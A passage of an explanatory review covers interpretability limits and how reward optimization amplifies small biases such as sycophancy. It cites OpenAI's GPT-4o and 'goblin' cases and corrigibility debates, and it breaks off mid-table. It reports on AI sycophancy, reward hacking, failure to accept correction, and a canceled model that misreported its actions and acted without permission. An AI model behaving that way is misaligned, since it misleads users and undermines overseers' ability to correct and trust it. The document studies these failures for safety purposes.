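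Results from 2026 are better in some settings. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model, although its transcoders still leave 20–30% of the variation in activations unexplained. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time on prompts about an agent's memory.

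Small circuits can also look more complete than they are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews an experiment on subject–verb agreement in which about 100 features accounted for most of a small model's performance. The circuits the researchers interpreted were even smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means full performance. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

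Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured the loss across an entire small model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 working parts and trained a second network to estimate which parts matter for each token. On average, only 205 did. With all the parts in place, the model's loss was 2.72, close to the original's 2.71. Keeping only the parts with an estimated importance above zero raised the loss to 2.94. The original model had reached that level after about 12% of its training, so the parts rated as unimportant together accounted for most of the improvement in loss after that point.

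A method can reconstruct a model's activations less accurately and still preserve more of its behavior. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active of a model's own neurons in each layer and applied a simple learned correction. This reproduced the activations much less accurately than transcoders did but matched the model's predictions better. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to behavior. Many transcoder features also changed from one training run to the next, unless they corresponded to individual neurons. A weak feature may therefore be an artifact of the tool used to find it, which is a good reason to discard it.

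### Structure in the reconstruction error

If reconstruction error were random noise, its effects would mostly cancel. Engels and colleagues tested whether the error is random by trying to predict it from the original activations with a linear formula, which should be impossible for pure noise. In most layers, the formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size. It also explained about half of the error itself, with a range of 15% to 72% across autoencoders. Larger autoencoders mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

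The predictable part of the error shrinks as autoencoders grow, so it probably includes features that the autoencoder hasn't learned yet. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active features was fixed. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part and found that the unpredictable part was harder to reconstruct and that its features were less interpretable. Both parts made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is safe to dismiss as noise.

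*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders only on clinical text. Their error was smaller than that of general-purpose autoencoders and contained less structure that could be predicted. A researcher studying one subject can therefore recover some of what a general-purpose autoencoder discards by training one on text about that subject.

### Removing parts one at a time

Researchers can test whether part of a network matters by removing it, which is called ablation. This test can badly understate a part's importance when other parts compensate. In a well-studied example, GPT-2 Small reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". Three attention heads, parts that carry information from earlier tokens, account for much of this prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes the log-odds of "Mary"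 over "John" by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that no measurement of individual parts in the intact model can always distinguish a backup from a useless part. A perfect backup has no effect until the main part fails, much like one of Bai and Zhi's interchangeable training examples. Their solution is to measure each candidate twice:

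$$\text{growth} = (\text{effect of removing it after the main parts}) - (\text{effect of removing it alone})$$

A backup has high growth and a useless part has none. When the experimenters ranked GPT-2's heads by growth, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The result depended on removing the right three heads, since removing other trios that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups.

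Compensation doesn't always come from a dormant backup. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the verdict. Instead of deleting those neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed their signal gradually and measured how much each later part *r* contributed to the verdict:

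$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope γᵣ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Parts with a negative slope are called "counterweights". The counterweights highlighted in the paper already oppose the verdict in the intact model, so weakening the main neurons also weakens that opposition and makes the damage look smaller than it should.

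Both mechanisms may operate in the same network. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information in a Pythia model. Backup heads responded more strongly, while another group of heads almost stopped suppressing the answer.

Adding up the effects of separate removals can also overstate their joint effect. *Accordion* (2026) tests a model that runs some of its layers more than once. Removing the repeated pass from each of three layers separately raised the loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing all three repeated passes together raised it by 8.07 thousandths. In four of the paper's eight comparisons, the joint effect was between 15% and 33% of the sum of the separate effects, and in the other four it was within 4% of that sum.

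The effects of removing different parts of a model sometimes add almost exactly. Bushnaq and colleagues examined two parts that help a model close an angled bracket. Removing one lowered the probability of the right answer from 54.7% to 15.8%, removing the other lowered it to 24.3%, and removing both lowered it to 4.6%. The joint removal was needed to establish that the effects add. In log-odds, the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32, which sum to 3.19 when added before rounding, and the joint drop is 3.22.

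### Removing everything else

Removing all the discarded parts at once can also mislead. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a model that gives "her" a probability of 58.6% after "The princess lost". When they kept only six parts of the model, the probability rose to 89.5%, and the same six parts also gave the right answer for "The lady lost". Someone could easily conclude from this that the rest of the network contributes nothing useful here.

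Bushnaq and colleagues then kept the six parts and searched for the most damaging way to remove the others, fully or partially. The probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. Some of the discarded parts make other words more likely, and others make those words less likely. Removing all of them eliminates both effects, but removing only some can leave the first effect with nothing to offset it. With a larger explanation of 150 parts, the probability of "her" was still 44.3% after the same kind of search.

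This test can be too strict because an adversarial search picks effects that point the same way, so it can combine faint interference that would normally cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of the whole model withstood a short search reasonably well but failed badly under a longer one. They think an explanation only has to survive the removals that someone might realistically make when studying or editing the model.

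### The case for short explanations

Most of a network has little to do with any particular question, and a short explanation can make correct predictions without covering the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues defend leaving out parts that matter only in extremely rare combinations, since this makes a description much shorter while losing little accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predict the effects of interventions fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature.

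Influence can also be highly concentrated. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) examined a small three-layer network with over a billion paths from input to output and found that less than 0.1% of them accounted for half of the output, whereas it took close to 10% of a layer's neurons to account for the same share. But 0.1% of a billion paths is still a million, and the remaining paths account for the other half of the output.

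The defense is weaker for behaviors with widely spread causes, such as answers produced by model hypnosis. Subliminal learning may be another case, although researchers disagree about whether students of prompted teachers learn a steering vector. Hadley and Gultepe checked which words fine-tuning had promoted most in such students, and the list for Gemma included "loneliness" and "infants". For students whose teachers had received their preference through a steering vector, the list included "Cats" and "Dogs". A search for one strong feature can therefore fail even when the behavior is clearly present, though this doesn't prove that thousands of weak features carry the preference.

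A short explanation may also fail to carry over to the next prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the most important 10% of neurons for each of 1,000 examples of a task. Typically, only about 4% of those neurons recurred in at least half of the examples. For larger parts, such as attention heads, the choice of method mattered more than the task. The sets chosen by two methods for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (where 1 means identical), while the sets chosen by one method for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A part that one method discards as weak may therefore rank among the strongest under another.

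Some researchers try to make the network itself sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) argues that ordinary models often spread a behavior over too many parts to interpret, and retrains them to use fewer connections. In GPT-2, the retrained model's circuits overlapped with the original circuits by only 40–50%, so an explanation of the retrained model isn't an explanation of the original. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains sparse models from the start, which takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of the same ability. Even in these models, some concepts remain spread over several parts.

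### When ignoring weak features is justified

Weak features are safe to ignore when their combined influence would be small even if they all pushed in the same direction. This total includes everything a cutoff discards, including the error nodes. The size of the largest discarded feature is almost useless for estimating it.

If the discarded features have a large combined effect, the retained features must reproduce the behavior on the kinds of prompts that matter, without error nodes to fill the gaps. This result should also hold when researchers remove different combinations of the discarded features, including combinations chosen to cause damage. If removing a part alone seems to have no effect, researchers should also test removing it after the main parts are gone.

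These conditions are realistic for a narrow question, such as which features contribute most to one answer. They are much harder to meet for a claim that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, because the cause of such a tendency could lie entirely among the discarded features. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of relying on interpretability for safety. Finding no strong feature is not enough to support claims of this kind, so developers also need to test the behavior directly.

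## How optimization enlarges a small bias in the reward

A model with no harmful features can still acquire harmful behavior in its next round of training. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, so a trait that earns slightly more reward than it deserves can spread. The best-studied example is sycophancy, such as agreeing that unused muscle turns into fat because the user suggested it. OpenAI has traced both the sycophancy of one version of GPT-4o and its models' later habit of mentioning goblins to the reward signals used in training.

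In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimization enlarges a small bias in the reward. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. They count a response as sycophantic only if the prompt signals a false belief and the response endorses it, which excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

### Reweighting responses by their reward

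Developers usually want training to raise the average reward without moving the model too far from where it started. A standard way to express this is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, π is the trained model, π_base is the starting model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The number β sets the optimization pressure, because a larger β makes departures from the starting model cheaper. For each prompt, the best possible solution is

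$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here *Z* is the average of *e*^(βr) over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Actual training only approximates this solution.

Suppose agreeing responses score Δ higher than correcting ones but the scores are otherwise spread out in the same way. Δ is then the reward tilt toward agreement. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(βΔ), which is the same as adding βΔ to the log-odds. If βΔ is 5, a behavior that started at 1% ends up at 60%:

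| Starting rate | βΔ = 1 | βΔ = 2 | βΔ = 5 | βΔ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

A very small tilt is enough if the pressure is high. With β at 50, a tilt of 0.1 produces the 60%, even though raters with that tilt prefer the agreeing response only 52.5% of the time. Shapira and colleagues examined values of β from 1 to 100.

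Their general result covers any pattern of scores. Let *g* be 1 for responses with a trait and 0 for the rest. The trait's rate then changes by

$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}\bigl(g,\,e^{\beta r}\bigr)$$

The covariance is calculated over the starting model's responses and is positive when responses with the trait tend to have a high weight *e*^(βr). A reward error that adds the same amount to every response to a prompt therefore changes nothing. An error also leaves the trait's rate unchanged if the scores are unrelated to the trait.

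Under weak pressure, the change is approximately β*p*(1 − *p*)Δ, where *p* is the trait's starting rate and Δ is the difference in average reward. For a 1% behavior with βΔ at 0.1, the increase is about a tenth of a percentage point. *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero if the model almost always or almost never shows the trait. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy hardly grows when the starting model is confident in its answer regardless of what the user believes. But a trait can still grow a lot when *p*(1 − *p*) is small, since it is only about 0.01 in the example that reaches 60%. For a rare trait, the quantity to watch is *p* multiplied by *e*^(βΔ).

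Strong pressure can even reverse the direction of the change, because rare responses with very high scores start to dominate. In a version of a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing response scores 1. Correcting responses score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 2. Agreeing responses score much higher on average, so weak pressure makes the model more sycophantic. But once β exceeds about 4.6, the few high-scoring corrections get enough weight to push sycophancy below its starting rate. Similarly, a few agreeing responses with extreme scores could make a model sycophantic even though the reward favors correction on average.

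### Picking the best of many samples

A developer can also apply pressure without further training, by sampling *N* responses to a prompt and returning the one with the highest reward. If *U* is the share of responses that score no higher than a given response, this method multiplies that response's probability by

$$N\,U^{N-1}$$

and the trait's rate changes by *N* times the covariance between *g* and *U*^(*N*−1). With *N* at 1,000, the very best response has a weight of 1,000, while a response that beats 99% of the others has a weight of only 0.04.

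If responses with a certain trait always rank first, one of them is selected whenever at least one appears among the *N* samples. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the share of responses with the trait. A trait present in 0.1% of responses is selected 1% of the time with 10 samples, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

A modest bias in the reward has a smaller effect because other qualities also influence the score. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and the 1% of responses that agree with the user score half a standard deviation higher on average. Picking the best of 1,000 responses then raises the rate of agreement from 1% to about 4%. Picking the best of *N* makes any response at most *N* times as likely, so it can't raise a trait's rate from *p* to more than *pN*, however much the reward model overrates the trait.

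### From raters' preferences to the learned reward

Optimization amplifies a bias but doesn't create it, so the bias must come from the learned reward. Shapira and colleagues trace it to comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data, the bias equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in these pairs.

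The average log-odds that agreement beats a correction can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine-tenths of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other tenth are so bad that they win 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet its learned reward is on average about 0.09 lower than that of corrections. Counting how often raters prefer agreement therefore doesn't reliably show which way the reward is tilted.

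Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For this case, Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward still favors agreement if the raters' average log-odds exceed

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where ε is the model's average error in predicting the raters' preferences, and every preference probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of one percentage point and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.11, equivalent to a preference of about 53% to 47%.

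Raters might favor agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the second problem is worst when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses to it.

Adding raters does not necessarily reduce bias in preference data. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider how stress or distress during the work might affect people's ratings. Independent effects that center on each rater's usual judgment average out, but a shift that many raters share does not. Chance typically moves an overall preference rate by half a percentage point in 10,000 comparisons and by a twentieth of a point in a million. A shared lean of 2.5 points would be just as large in both datasets, and measuring agreement between raters would not reveal it. They present this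 as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

### Measuring the tilt

To find out how common a bias toward agreement is, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions from public benchmarks. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models.

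The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar across three reward models ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

Shapira and colleagues also sampled *N* responses per prompt from a different model and picked the one with the highest reward. As *N* grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased on those where it favored correction. The model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

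Part of the measured bias may come from the reward models scoring tone as well as agreement. The experimenters obtained the two sets of responses by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and the supportive responses may have sounded more encouraging or confident.

Although the reward favored correction on most prompts, sycophancy can still rise overall. Suppose it starts at 10% on every prompt, and βΔ is +3 on 35% of prompts and −3 on the rest. The rate climbs to 69% on the first group and falls to 0.6% on the second, so the average rises to about 25%. An uncommon behavior has much more room to increase than to decrease, so opposite tilts on different prompts don't cancel as they would if they all affected the same answer.

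### A minimal penalty

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to training that would keep sycophancy from increasing. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that endorses a user's false belief, where

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average values of *e*^(βr) among agreeing and correcting responses. In the simple case where agreement scores Δ higher across the board, the penalty is exactly Δ. Of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, the result is the closest (in KL divergence) to what ordinary training would have produced. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also describe a single penalty that holds sycophancy steady on average.

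They did not test the penalty, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy in best-of-*N* selection. In practice, the penalty requires a reliable way to detect when a model agrees with a false belief. This is hard because users often only hint at what they believe, and a model can endorse a belief by leaving things out. Training against an imperfect detector also favors the kinds of agreement it misses.

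Those misses can have a large effect. In the example where agreement starts at 1% and βΔ is 5, sycophancy rises to about 14% if the detector catches 90% of agreeing responses, compared with 60% without a penalty and 1% with a perfect detector. The detector misses about 94% of the remaining sycophantic responses, so a developer who used it to check the result would find less than 1% sycophancy.

### When sycophancy appears in training

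The penalty keeps sycophancy at the starting model's level, which may already be high. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories, from early pretraining to release. They showed each model a short account of a moral choice and inserted a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as if the model had given it. The user then disagreed without offering new evidence. They measured how much more often the model dropped its verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

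In most of the training histories, models gave way to users even before any fine-tuning. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, a user's disagreement made OLMo-3 7B 24 percentage points more likely to drop its verdict. This effect rose to 59 points within 2,000 steps once the training data included instructions and answers. For Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 points to 27. Across 29 histories, the effect typically changed by 11 points between the base model and the released model, rising in some and falling in others.

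Fine-tuning had a clearer effect on which questions a model gave way on. For Tülu-3 8B, using the version saved after its own preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting those questions. Using a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. Reward tilts that differ from prompt to prompt could produce this pattern, although Huang and Cai didn't measure rewards.

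These results weaken the common view that preference training is the source of sycophancy. But Huang and Cai supplied the model's first answer and counted every change of verdict, including changes from wrong to right. They cite a smaller study in which base models, unlike fine-tuned models, rarely gave up their own correct answers when simply challenged.

### Heavy and light tails

Sycophancy is a known error that gives sycophantic responses a roughly constant advantage. A reward model also makes errors that nobody has identified, and whether these are dangerous depends partly on how extreme the largest ones are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as *V* + *X*, where *V* is a response's true quality and *X* is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

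An error or reward has a heavy tail if the chance that it exceeds a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*, and a light tail otherwise. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward has a heavy tail, some models earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. One can build such a model by taking the responses that score above some very high value *t* and raising their total probability to *c*/*t*. These responses alone then add at least *c* to the average reward.

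Suppose the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³, and *c* is 10. When *t* is 1,000, the model gives extreme responses 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.15. When *t* is a million, it gives them once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is about 0.0003. The reward gain is at least as large in the second case, though the model looks almost identical to the original. If the extreme scores are all errors, the model is no more useful than the original. If the tail were light, so that the chance of a score above *t* was *e*^(−*t*), the same method would give a divergence of about 10, even for very large *t*.

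This shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found mostly light tails. An automated search for high-scoring text found only strings that the language model would almost never write. Using the best of these strings in 1% of responses would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

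Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the model's true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The independence condition is hard to relax. In their counterexample, quality follows a bell curve, and errors occur only in responses of middling quality, where they average zero. Selecting for very high reward then yields average quality, because very high scores come mostly from large errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains why training against a reward model often makes a language model worse in practice. Sycophancy is one example of such dependence, since the error occurs in answers that are wrong.

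Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. If quality and error jointly follow a bell curve, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, the average quality of responses that score above a high threshold *m* is approximately

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\,m$$

They show that quality keeps rising with *m* as long as *a* is greater than *b*. But if the error varies more than quality, a strong enough negative covariance makes *a* + *c* negative, and more selection lowers quality. The sum *a* + *c* is the covariance between quality and reward, so checking its sign is the same test Shapira and colleagues apply to sycophancy.

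Majka and El-Mhamdi also built an example in which the error is heavy-tailed and depends on quality, and strong selection drives quality to its minimum. Making the tail somewhat lighter in this example speeds up the decline. The weight of the tail alone therefore does not determine whether an error is safe.

Developers can limit extreme scores by capping the reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that this backfires when real outcomes are themselves heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, because a capped reward leaves out huge gains and losses. Developers can also change the penalty. In simulations in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), heavy-tailed rewards under a KL penalty made true reward rise at first and then fall. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which punishes concentration on rare outliers more heavily, gave a more reliable signal.

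### Small errors in an AI's aims

Researchers disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to the aims of much more capable AI systems. Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, argues that strong optimization makes otherwise negligible details matter. For example, a number drawn from a standard bell curve exceeds 4 only about 0.003% of the time, but the largest of a million such numbers almost certainly does.

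Garrabrant's other example concerns a tiny error in the target. If you draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and take the one farthest from 0.499, the result is usually near 0 or near 1, with almost equal chances. Changing the target to 0.501 hardly matters. With a million numbers, the result is almost certainly close to 1 if the target is 0.499 and close to 0 if it is 0.501. The two targets would seem interchangeable in a test with ten numbers.

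Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that an AI's aims don't have to be exactly right, because a nearly right system can help correct its own flaws. A corrigible AI keeps its overseer informed and lets the overseer fix it or switch it off. Even if it knows the overseer's preferences only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would want it to know them better. Christiano compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps correct themselves.

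The argument applies only to an AI that wants to accept correction, either as an end in itself or because its overseer wants it to. Christiano accepts that if an AI is corrigible only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals, a slight difference in those goals could make the two adversaries.

A system can drift in a vast number of ways, and its chance of correcting all of them depends on how strongly the failures are correlated, as with small effects on behavior. If there were a million ways and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of going uncorrected, the chance of correcting them all would be only 37%. But a single disposition, such as a general willingness to accept correction, could lead the system to correct nearly all of them.

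Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, expects self-correction to stop too early. Engineers who test a cargo ship on a lake can fix every leak they find and still not know whether it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Similarly, developers can fix the faults that appear in tests, but not those that appear only after an AI has learned much more and helped to redesign itself. Training a model on its observed failures may also hide the cause instead of removing it. Gillen considers failure on this path nearly certain, but bases that estimate on imagining hidden faults in systems that don't exist yet, and acknowledges that this method could be biased in either direction.

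*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) offers a way to modify nearly any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts later changes to the goal, without loss of performance. If this works in advanced systems, an AI's willingness to accept correction would depend much less on how close its original goal was to the right one, though developers would still have to notice what needed correcting.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a position between these views. It accepts that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would create a nearly worthless world, but argues that developers don't have to build such an AI. They can aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people or seize power, and those refusals need only work in the situations the AI actually meets. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even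 though carefully altered pictures still fool it.

The effect of a small error therefore depends on where the error is. An error in the goal being maximized grows with the strength of the search, as in Garrabrant's example. A rule against certain actions isn't maximized, so a slightly wrong rule may work almost as well as a perfect one. But if the AI also pursues a goal that the rule obstructs, its search will favor any harmful action the rule fails to cover, much as training favors the sycophancy that a detector misses. Carlsmith recognizes this danger, along with the commercial pressure to build AI that pursues long-term results. Although more optimistic than Gillen, Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the refusals of smarter-than-human systems with alien motivations.

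### When ignoring a bias in the reward is justified

A bias in the reward is safe to ignore if it affects all of a model's likely responses to a prompt equally. If it favors some responses over others, it is safe to ignore only if it is unrelated to any trait that matters, including overall quality.

A bias toward a known trait can also be ignored if optimization is too weak to make the trait common. For best-of-*N* selection, *pN* must be small, where *p* is the trait's starting rate. For training, *p* · *e*^(βΔ) must be small, where Δ is the largest advantage that a response with the trait could plausibly have. Both conditions are easier to meet if the starting model almost never shows the trait. They must hold for each type of prompt, because averages can hide prompts where the trait is becoming more common.

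Light tails in the distribution of unidentified errors are reassuring only if the errors are also independent of quality. Developers can rarely establish this, so they need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model. Before training, they can use little compute to test the reward model by picking the highest-reward response from increasingly many samples and measuring its quality independently. If quality keeps rising with the reward, the remaining errors are tolerable up to the optimization pressure tested, but stronger pressure requires a new test.

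## Small training changes in deployed models

Developers often make several changes at once to a deployed model, and they may train its successor partly on its outputs. Small biases can therefore build up within one update or across generations of models. OpenAI has described a case of each.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launching the model in ChatGPT. The update it rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025 combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

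One change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

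Some invented numbers illustrate how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores agreement with a false belief 0.10 lower than a correction, and each of three new signals scores it 0.08 higher. Each new signal takes 20% of the total weight away from the primary reward. If agreement starts at 10% and the optimization pressure β is 50, training gives these results:

| New signals | Overall reward tilt | Rate of agreement |
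|---|---|---|
| None | −0.100 | 0.07% |
| One | −0.064 | 0.45% |
| Two | −0.028 | 2.7% |
| Three | +0.008 | 14% |

Each signal adds 1.8 to the log-odds. A developer who tests the signals separately sees three increases, each of less than half a percentage point, and in each test the overall reward still discourages agreement.

OpenAI tested the combined GPT-4o model before launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions. But none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a bias in those ratings could distort both the training and the test. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

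By Sunday, April 27, GPT‑4o's sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, gave more weight to hands-on testing and promised to announce even subtle updates. It appears to have acted on the first promise in September 2026, when it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model wasn't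 always honest about which actions it had taken and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission.

### The goblins

The second case developed over several models. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed the increases while investigating complaints that the model was overfamiliar, but they did not look especially alarming. By March 2026, when GPT-5.4 came out, some users were complaining that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*.

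OpenAI found that the words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality with a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it.

The system prompt explained only part of this. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

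OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words became more frequent by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For a rare word, equal proportional increases mean nearly equal increases in log-odds. In the simple model of triggers and poisoned documents, training seems to have raised *a*, the general tendency, much more than *w*, the additional effect of the prompt.

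OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Many of that model's fine-tuning examples contained "goblin" or "gremlin", and it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it launched without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction against using them to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's search also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were mentioned too often, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

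### Evidence and inference

OpenAI's figures show that the Nerdy reward favored creature words and that the words also spread to other conversations. Outsiders can't check the company's logs, but they noticed some of the same things. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a post about the Codex instruction, written the day before OpenAI's explanation.

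OpenAI presents its claim that the Nerdy reward caused the wider spread as an inference. Another reward that favored playful language could have raised both rates at once. Training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward would test the claim directly, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. The later fixes can't settle the question either, because the company removed the reward and filtered the data together.

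The explanation for GPT-4o is less certain. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment" and writes that the changes "may have" contributed. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic than the old one, so something in the update caused this. But the company hasn't shown how much each change contributed or whether it took several of them. The new feedback signal could have caused most of the increase.

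### When a model's outputs train its successor

OpenAI describes its model's growing use of "goblin" as a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word. The model then uses the word more often, including in answers that developers later collect as fine-tuning examples. Training on those examples makes the word more common still, and if the developers also use them to train the next model, that model will use the word often too.

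If each generation multiplies the odds of a trait by 1.5, ten generations multiply them by about 58. If each generation were equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by 1.5, the typical change after ten generations would be a factor of only about 3.6. A trait that people or reward models consistently favor is closer to the first case, because the changes go in the same direction.

A judge's scores can also pass on a trait, as in the work on subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect grows when training is repeated, again using number lists. An unbiased student model wrote five lists for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same model with a system prompt telling it to love cats, lions or pandas. The researchers calculated how much the system prompt raised the judge's log-probability for each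 list, then labeled the highest-scoring list as preferred and the lowest as rejected. They trained one student on these labels and another on the reversed labels, and compared how much each liked the animal. They then repeated the process with the trained students.

The effect strengthened in the second round with supervised fine-tuning but weakened with direct preference optimization:

| Animal | Change with supervised fine-tuning | Change with direct preference optimization |
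|---|---|---|
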